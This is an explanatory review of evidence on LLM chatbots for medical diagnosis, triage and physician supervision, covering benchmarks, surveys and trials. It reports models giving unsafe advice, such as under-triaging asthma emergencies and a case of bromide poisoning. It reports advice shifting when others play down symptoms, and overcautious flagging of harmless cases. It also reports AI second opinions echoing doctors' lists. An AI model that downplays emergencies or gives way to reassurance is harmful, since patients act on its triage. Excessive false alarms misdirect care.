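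The third row includes doctors answering questions that require a full set of correct options, which the Mass General Brigham study did not. The two physicians got 19% and 29% of them wrong, and the models between 19% and 43%, with no significant difference. These questions mostly test knowledge, so the results don't show how doctors would do on a differential diagnosis, but they do show that competent specialists often fail when the whole set has to be right.

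A much larger test measures what a model would do for the patient, regardless of its diagnosis. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded in 2026) introduced NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 cases, with ten variants of each, based on real messages that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting each one would cause. The researchers then compared these ratings with the advice of 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering.

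Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. This supports part of Succi's concern, since models left things out far more often than they recommended something dangerous. However, the automated grader counted a step as missing if the model implied it without stating it.

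Doctors also left things out. When 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases, the leading models working alone outscored them, even when the physicians had help from an AI model. The cases were puzzling outpatient problems, not emergencies, and the researchers had filled in some missing details. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models do worse than doctors as soon as a case is unclear.

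Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), released on October 1, tests the newest models with published results on sparse information. Its cases resemble Succi's example of the breathless patient more closely than the MSD Manual's do. Each model gets the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, but no vital signs, examination or tests. It lists up to five diagnoses and decides whether to flag one as dangerous enough for urgent tests or a referral.

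| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

Apart from Llama, none of the 20 models missed a pulmonary embolism. They had more trouble with diseases whose symptoms are less obvious. GPT-6 Astra, for example, missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers.

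The low miss rates come with many false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have something serious. At its rates, Claude Opus 5.5 would catch 49 of them but also flag about 263 of the other 950, so only about one flag in six would be justified.

The test used synthetic patients, each with one of only 49 conditions. Cortico Health Technologies sells clinical software, and it used three of the highest-ranked models to help write the rules or the reference answers. The company also excluded cases in which the right answer wasn't clear from so little information. In an audit, reviewers judged 27% of the models' answers to such cases unsafe, compared with 15% for the cases it kept. The published scores therefore leave out many of the patients for whom scarce information is most dangerous. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows whether a general practitioner would flag fewer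 healthy people without missing more sick ones.

Nobody appears to have rerun the PrIME-LLM test on models released since the study, so it is unknown whether the 2026 models would still fail more than 80% of its differential diagnosis questions.

### Is the weakness built into the models?

Succi claims that the weakness is inherent in the architecture of LLMs, but in the paper Rao and colleagues wrote only that it "persists across model generations."

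The emergency records are evidence against an architectural limit, because o1 lost less accuracy than the doctors did when information was scarce. Newer LLMs should also run into the same limit as older ones, but GPT-6 Astra flagged far fewer harmless cases than GPT-5.2 did with equally little information, and it missed dangers at almost the same rate.

The omissions in NOHARM also seem to be partly a default behavior that instructions can change. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models did better when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, which suggests that the models could already supply some of the steps they had left out. The clinical search tools, which are also built on LLMs, made the fewest severe errors although they had no more information about the patient.

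Some of the evidence supports Succi. o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Every model in NOHARM also did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice. One would expect this from a system that responds partly to superficial details, and it is a real risk when a description is short. But the drop varied between systems and was smaller for the clinical search tools. The weakness is real, but it is shrinking in at least some respects, and there is little support for the claim that it is inherent.

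These results don't test Succi's other claim, that LLMs are poor at getting the information they need, because a nurse, a doctor or the writer of the case had always gathered the facts first.

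## What happens when patients check symptoms with a chatbot

A person who checks symptoms at home has to do three things that the Mass General Brigham test left out: choose what to report, work out what the reply means and decide whether to get care. A patient who is short of breath, for example, may not mention last week's long flight because they don't know that hours of sitting still can cause a clot. If the chatbot lists asthma, anxiety and a clot as possible causes, the patient may settle on the least frightening one. Even a patient who understands that a clot is possible may still stay home because the emergency department is expensive and an hour away.

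### How many people ask, and why

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all respondents used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Many wanted help with something a doctor had already told them, such as a diagnosis (22%) or lab results (20%).

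Other surveys give lower figures, mostly because their questions differed. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports an earlier Pew survey that counted only people who got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. KFF's March poll (KFF, 2026) counted anyone who had used AI for health in the past year, and its June poll (KFF, 2026) reported how many did so every month.

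| Survey dates | Who counted as a user | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | About 20% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | Used AI for health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

Pew used the loosest measure in its June survey, asking whether people ever did this. It also listed eight specific purposes, which probably reminded some people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), only people who already used chatbots, 51% of adults, got this question, and half of them had asked about the cause of symptoms. KFF's monthly figure is oddly close to its figure for the whole year. Use may have grown between the two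 polls, or the closeness may reflect their margins of error, which are three percentage points each. The growth over a longer period is clearer, because KFF's figure for monthly use was 17% in June 2024.

KFF found that about one in five users cited cost and about one in five cited lack of access, but these shares varied widely by age and income. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said they couldn't afford to see anyone. In a survey by the polling company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health, 27% of recent users said they hadn't wanted to pay for a doctor's visit. That is higher than KFF's 19% for cost, as one would expect, since many people who could afford a visit would prefer not to pay for it.

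But lack of care doesn't explain most of the use. In Pew's survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. The argument that a chatbot is better than no care applies to a minority of users.

KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a health professional, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. KFF did not ask how ill the others were, so the poll can't show how many of them a chatbot kept from care they needed. Someone with a cold who reads sound advice and stays home has used the chatbot well, but is counted in the same group as someone who needed a doctor and didn't see one.

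Users' satisfaction doesn't show that the advice was right, either. In Pew's survey, 95% of users called the information at least somewhat helpful, but someone a chatbot has wrongly reassured will probably say the same, at least for a few days.

### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to respond as though they had the symptoms at home.

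Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 answers.

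Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing what to do, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

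The conversations show where the right answer got lost.

| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The first drop came mainly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

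The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. Yet in KFF's May survey, 69% of monthly users were confident that they could tell true from false health information when it came from AI.

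Part of the second drop comes from how the answers were scored. An answer passed if it included one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants listed fewer conditions than the models did. The results on what to do matter more, because patients don't need to name their disease if they go to the right place for care.

Those results also mean that more of the blame lies with the models. Even when given every detail, they chose the wrong course of action in nearly 44% of cases, so a participant who reported everything and followed the advice would often have gone to the wrong place. The transcripts include some plainly bad advice. Two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain part of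 a US phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

In the experiment, the chatbots gave some wrong advice, and people did not use some of the good advice. A more knowledgeable model would help with the wrong advice, but for people to use good advice, the chatbot has to ask better questions and say more clearly what they should do. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with LLMs playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, which was better than people did, and their results predicted the human results poorly. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problems people have when using it.

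The participants were not ill, and they were paid £2.25 to take part. A frightened person might describe symptoms more fully or read the reply more carefully, or might panic and do neither. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, and Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on tests, but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. The study shows that nobody can infer a patient's decision from a model's score, but it does not show that today's chatbots are useless to patients.

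### Chatbots that interview the patient

If missing information is much of the problem, a chatbot that takes a proper history should do better. Such a chatbot would also test Succi's view that LLMs are poor at getting the information they need.

In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom began, where it is, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions. Participants could report a diagnosis from a health professional at the time or two weeks later, and clinicians compared it with the chatbot's top five suggestions.

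The versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that didn't. The reported diagnosis was on the list 77.5% of the time for versions that used the standard medical questions and 72.1% of the time for those that generated their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini could evidently generate suitable questions without a doctor's script.

The researchers also gave clinicians the same conversations and asked for their own lists. The chatbot's lists were more accurate, especially where the clinicians were least confident. This is evidence against the claim that models' accuracy falls more than doctors' when information is scarce. But the clinicians had to work from someone else's interview and, as Breda and colleagues acknowledge, might have asked different questions.

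The results also call for caution because only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and the clinicians evaluated only 517 of them. Some people may have misremembered what their doctor said. Others had lived with a chronic illness for years and could describe it in ways a newly ill person couldn't. The study measured whether the right disease was on the chatbot's list, but half of the Oxford participants' errors came after that stage. Breda and colleagues did not measure whether users understood the list or went to the right place for care.

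A purpose-built symptom checker may also help patients choose appropriate care. In a summary for 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) describes research by Cotte and colleagues, who looked at the care patients intended to get and actually got after using such a tool. Patients were less uncertain afterward and used health services more appropriately. The result may not carry over to ChatGPT, because a tool that always runs through a set of questions and ends with one recommendation is quite different from an open conversation.

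### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The most widely reported test of a consumer product was of ChatGPT Health. The product had a disclaimer about diagnosis, but OpenAI said it could recommend how urgently someone should follow up with a clinician. That recommendation is triage, and the patient acts on it without a clinician reviewing it first.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot within weeks of its launch. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included measurements such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 runs, the chatbot had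 to choose one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

News reports focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot recommended the emergency department all 128 times. Including those answers would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to include, so neither is the true rate.

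The chatbot failed on an asthma case in which a 36-year-old man was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with measurements, it identified his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough. But it gave that sign too little weight and suggested seeing a doctor within a day or two, reasoning that he could still speak in full sentences.

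Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that reassurance from other people could change the advice. When two levels of urgency were reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of runs that included a comment playing down the symptoms and in 3.3% of runs without one. Slightly more than half of all shifts were toward less urgent care, though nearly all remained acceptable to the doctors.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the test, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that "this study design does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." That is true, since the researchers made the chatbot pick a letter and did not let it ask questions. But the researchers reasonably argued that the chatbot was unlikely to perform better in real use, because patients give less complete information than doctors writing a scenario. Whether it does depends on whether asking questions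 helps it more than patients' vagueness hurts it.

A second team tested how much the format mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself because they couldn't get it in Australia. The models' failure rate on the four emergency cases changed sharply with the format.

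| How the model received the case | How it answered | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording, test instructions removed | In its own words | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | In its own words | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |

The 50% figure is weaker confirmation of the original result than it appears, because none of the answers it counts told the patient to wait and see. They typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the symptoms got worse. Two LLM judges had to assign each answer to one of the four options, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours." When the models that wrote the answers had to respond to the same message with the letter of an option, most chose the emergency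 department.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate depends on how it was measured. A doctor they asked to review some of the answers did not agree that the man with asthma, on his symptoms alone, had to go to the emergency department at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that no experienced clinician would delay. If doctors disagree about the case that accounted for most of the failures, the 52% figure is weakly supported.

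But the models still made errors in the replication. With the original wording and instructions, they sent the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. When they answered the rewritten patient's message in their own words, they never made the emergency department their main recommendation. People at home usually have only symptoms to report, and across all the scenarios, answers in the models' own words were less accurate with symptoms alone (73%) than with measurements (85%).

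About 60% of the answers the models gave in their own words depended on something the patient had to check or watch for. A sensible doctor gives similar advice over the phone, and it works if the patient has, say, a glucose meter, understands the threshold and acts on it at two in the morning. The Oxford participants often included none of the correct suggestions in their final answer. A doctor may judge a conditional plan safe, but nobody has shown that patients follow such plans.

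Later models seem to miss fewer urgent problems, but still enough to matter. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. In 50 answers about high-risk situations, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough four times, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight times and Grok 4.1 eleven times. The gap between the best and worst is large enough that a patient's risk of getting such advice depends on which chatbot they use.

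ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to a crisis line, a feature meant for users in the most danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 runs without lab results and in none of the 16 that included normal lab results, although his danger was the same. It also appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Users could not learn from experience when to expect the banner.

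### What is known about harm

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented case of poisoning linked to a chatbot. A 60-year-old man wanted to cut table salt (sodium chloride) out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and he began to hallucinate. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause these symptoms.

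His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, bromide was among the answers. The reply included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received a correct answer about chemistry and applied it to food. ChatGPT may instead have wrongly recommended bromide for his diet. Without the transcript, nobody can tell which happened.

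Lawsuits require even more caution because a complaint gives one side's account before a court has tested it. Healthcare Brew mentions a suit alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach." A court would have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to a death and whether the company is legally responsible, and its verdict would settle only that case. Until then, the suit is evidence of what a family believes happened.

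This evidence doesn't show how often chatbot advice harms people. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to divide the number of people injured by the advice by the number who asked for it. Surveys give a rough estimate of how many people ask, but case reports include only the few injured people whose doctors thought to ask about a chatbot and then wrote the case up. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, so serious harm to one in a million of them would mean about 40 people every day, most of whom would never appear in a journal. The few published cases are also consistent with a much lower rate.

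Benefits are at least as hard to count. A woman who goes to the hospital because a chatbot mentioned a clot, and turns out to have one, appears in the records like any other patient. Researchers would also have to know what each person would have done without the chatbot. In the Oxford study, people without one often searched the internet, and those who did fared no worse than the chatbot users.

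*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that research on symptom assessment has relied largely on what people said they intended to do. Another review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes an experiment in which experts and lay people both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct. The review notes that the experimenters did not count actual misdiagnoses or delays, so the result is evidence only of potential harm.

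In a small survey reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 30 of 63 chatbot users had followed the chatbot's advice and 12 had checked it elsewhere. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites. It seems that many people read the answer and do nothing further, which would limit both the harm and the benefit.

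### What supervision can mean at home

A person at home with no doctor to review the replies can still involve a clinician before anything risky happens, and can use the chatbot in ways that reduce the errors these studies found. Nobody has tested most of the following habits in a trial, so they are only reasonable inferences.

Sudden breathlessness, chest pain, signs of a stroke or thoughts of suicide warrant a call to an emergency number or a crisis line, because describing them to a chatbot delays help. For less urgent problems, the patient should start with the facts a doctor would ask for: when the problem began, where it is, how bad it is, what changes it, existing illnesses, medicines and anything unusual in recent weeks. It may help to tell the chatbot to ask its questions before it suggests a cause, since the versions of Google's chatbot that did this were more accurate. It is also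 better to leave out a friend's opinion that the problem is nothing serious.

Asking "Could this be asthma?" tends to produce an answer about asthma. The breathless patient would do better to ask what else could cause the symptoms, which of those causes are dangerous, and what signs would mean going to the hospital immediately. These questions recover some of the differential diagnosis that a single answer leaves out. The patient should write down the warning signs and decide in advance to act on them. If the symptoms are getting worse, the patient should act on that even if the chatbot is reassuring. Asking again in a new conversation can show how much the advice varies, as it did for the two people who described the same brain hemorrhage, though anyone who always follows the more alarming answer will make some needless trips to the hospital.

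The rule should be stricter for medicines. Nobody should start, stop, swap or change the dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice alone, and the bromide case suggests extending this rule to supplements and chemical substitutes. A pharmacist can often answer questions about these changes by phone, without an appointment. This is full supervision because a professional checks the plan before the patient acts on it.

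Preparing for a visit is the use that best fits the Mass General Brigham recommendation, since the doctor is about to see the patient anyway. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that followed a set procedure. The second asked about the patient's situation, explained what would probably happen at the appointment, answered general questions, listed things to ask and wrote a summary. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 802 adults used one or the other.

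In a survey afterward, 73.8% of respondents who had used the structured chatbot felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of the others. More of them were also confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% versus 67.1%). Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones. They rated both types highly for safety.

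These gains are in how people felt and how the text read. Tan and colleagues had no group that prepared without a chatbot, and only about half the conversations led to a completed survey. The clinicians' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the patients', so a person can feel well prepared after a conversation that covered little. Still, anyone can copy the procedure with an ordinary chatbot by asking for each of the five parts in turn. Taking the summary to the appointment gives the doctor a chance to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

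Companies could do more than patients can, such as designing a chatbot to ask the basic questions before suggesting a cause, put the recommended action first, and ask an hour later whether the inhaler worked. The chatbot could also pass some conversations to a clinician. In a study of 98 patients at a Boston clinic, a chatbot talked with each patient up to five days before an appointment while a doctor watched live, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, and in the rest, the patient already had an appointment with a doctor who could work out the cause.

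Having a doctor watch every conversation would cost too much with millions of users, so a company would need software to choose which ones a clinician sees. The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health is a simple version of such software, and it missed most of the cases it was meant to catch. Software that flagged too many conversations could delay urgent cases. ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessary care, usually a routine appointment, in 65% of the cases where the patient could safely have stayed home. If each of those had gone to a nurse instead, people with sore throats would have been ahead of the breathless patient in the queue.

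## Does a supervising physician make the AI safer?

A hospital can assign a doctor to check the AI's output, which a patient at home cannot do. How much this protects patients depends on what the doctor checks and when. "Physician supervision" covers at least four arrangements, which catch different mistakes.

### Four ways to supervise

In the most familiar arrangement, a doctor consults the tool and then decides. The doctor has examined the breathless patient and can reject suggestions that don't fit, and the model may suggest a clot the doctor hadn't considered. But the doctor chooses when to ask, so the tool can't help if a difficult case looks simple and the doctor doesn't consult it. The effect on time is small and uncertain. In one trial described below, doctors with a chatbot spent a median of 519 seconds on a case and doctors without one spent 565, a difference that could be due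 to chance. In another, the chatbot made doctors slower.

A hospital can instead require a doctor to approve each output before it takes effect. The doctor can catch any error visible in the draft, such as a wrong dose, but will find it harder to notice that the AI never asked about a long flight, because the draft reads well without the answer. A clinic with 200 drafted replies a day would also need almost seven hours of a doctor's time to approve them at two minutes each.

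Reviewing a sample afterwards takes much less work, but it comes too late for the patients concerned and reliably catches only fairly common errors. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake in one output out of 1,000, reviewers who read 100 outputs have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one, and they would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Wu and colleagues raise the same objection, that sampling can't systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of this kind, which examined advice that an LLM had already given to clinicians in Kenya.

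The AI can also handle routine cases itself and refer the hard ones. This lets the doctor focus on the cases where review is most useful, but the doctor never sees a case that the software wrongly treats as easy. If 50 of 1,000 prescription renewals need a doctor, and the software refers 100, including 40 of those 50, the doctor reviews 90% fewer renewals, but ten patients miss a review they needed.

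A program can move from one of these arrangements to another. Utah, for example, plans to start with approval of every renewal and later switch to reviewing renewals afterwards. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move from reading every output to auditing, because doctors can't keep up with the volume.

### What the doctor has to get right

Succi's recommendation works only if the doctor notices the AI's errors without rejecting its correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. At the German Cancer Research Center, they asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer from an LLM that cites medical literature, and could change their own. When the AI was right, physicians who had answered wrongly switched to the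 right answer 64% of the time. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had answered correctly kept their answer 65% of the time.

A made-up example shows how these two rates combine. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 630 cases and both are wrong in 30. In 270 cases only the AI is right, and in 70 only the doctor is. If the doctor adopts a share *a* of the correct advice and resists a share *r* of the wrong advice, the number of wrong final answers is

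30 + 270(1 − *a*) + 70(1 − *r*)

| How the doctor treats the AI | Correct advice adopted (*a*) | Wrong advice resisted (*r*) | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 100% | 300 |
| Behaves like the dermatology physicians | 64% | 65% | 152 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Adopts more good advice, equally watchful | 90% | 65% | 82 |

At the dermatologists' rates, a doctor using the AI makes half as many errors as a doctor working alone, but more than the AI alone. A doctor who resists 65% of wrong advice would have to adopt at least 83% of correct advice to improve on the AI alone. This becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI were right in 980 cases, the same doctor would give about 117 wrong answers with its help, compared with 20 for the AI alone.

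The dermatology study had similar results. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw the AI's answer, but Chanda and colleagues' published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

The example counts every error equally, but a hospital should give more weight to the dangerous ones. If the 70 cases that only the doctor gets right include most of the clots the AI misses, supervision may be worth some extra mistakes about rashes. The example also gives the doctor and the AI the same information, as nearly all the trials do, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see that the patient is turning blue. On the other hand, doctors and AI probably struggle with many of the same cases, which leaves fewer errors for supervision to catch.

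### The early trials with GPT-4

The first randomized trials shaped the debate, though they used a model that is now long out of date. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial of 50 US physicians, half of whom were given GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

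Deference to the AI wasn't the main problem, since a doctor who had copied GPT-4's own answers would have scored 92%. The doctors may have ignored good advice, or they may never have received it, because they wrote their own prompts, while GPT-4 alone answered one that the researchers had carefully refined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations. Goh and colleagues themselves warned against treating the result as a case for autonomous AI, because clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts.

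*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a companion trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about what to do for patients in five cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, doctors without it scored 34%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The *Science* paper later compared the 34% with o1-preview's 89%. According to *AI Consilium*, the doctors with GPT-4 took longer than those without it.

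This time the doctors almost matched the AI, but the totals don't show how. They could have copied it, or rejected some of its good suggestions and added about as many of their own. Only doctors who did the second would have a chance of noticing a bad answer.

### Changing how doctors and AI work together

If doctors were failing to get good advice out of GPT-4, a better procedure for using it should help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions that made GPT-4 work through each case separately from the doctor, then produce a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians used this system on the same cases as in the 2024 trial. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the rest answered first and could then revise.

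| Test | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Companion trial, management | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

The AI on its own did no better than in 2024, so the doctors' improvement probably came from the procedure. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the cases where the AI gave the second opinion and fell in 12. Consulting the AI helped on average, but it made the doctor's decisions worse in about 8% of cases.

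The trial also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answer, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. If a doctor overlooks a clot and gives the AI a list of only asthma and pneumonia, the AI's list may omit the clot too. The AI should produce its list before it receives the doctor's.

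Wu and colleagues' newer trial gave doctors a much stronger model. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But some physicians never used the AI when they had access to it, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case. They also left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher and beaten GPT-5.4's own, because the doctors contributed something the AI lacked.

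Adam Rodman, who has argued for such trials, co-wrote the Goh, Everett and Wu studies and both Google studies described below. Much of this evidence therefore comes from one circle of researchers. Most of it also comes from written cases.

### When the advice is wrong

In the trials so far, the AI was usually right, so doctors did worse by ignoring it than by trusting it. Supervision is meant to catch the cases where the AI is wrong. Doctors can miss those cases because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should question it. Researchers can measure this bias by planting errors in the AI's answers.

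*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Half were offered ChatGPT-4o's unaltered advice on six cases, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Using the advice was optional, though NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians did. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

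The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. Its error rate was also artificial, with an error in half the cases. Doctors who see errors that often have more reason to be suspicious than doctors who see one in every 50 cases, so physicians supervising a good AI in practice might be less alert than those in the trial.

Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a red, yellow or green rating for each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three LLMs from different families generated the ratings, so the doctors were partly relying on other models to find the mistake.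 Such ratings could help decide which cases to refer to a doctor, although an error that all the models share would still be rated green.

Succi hoped that software that explained its output would make review easier, but the evidence is discouraging. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not solve the problem. Citations had a mixed effect in the dermatology study. Physicians who thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who saw support in the citations kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, while those who saw none kept it in 23 of 25.

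These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Some wrong answers may have been more believable than others, with or without a reference. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that an answer with a citation has been checked. Somebody has to open the source and see whether it applies to the patient.

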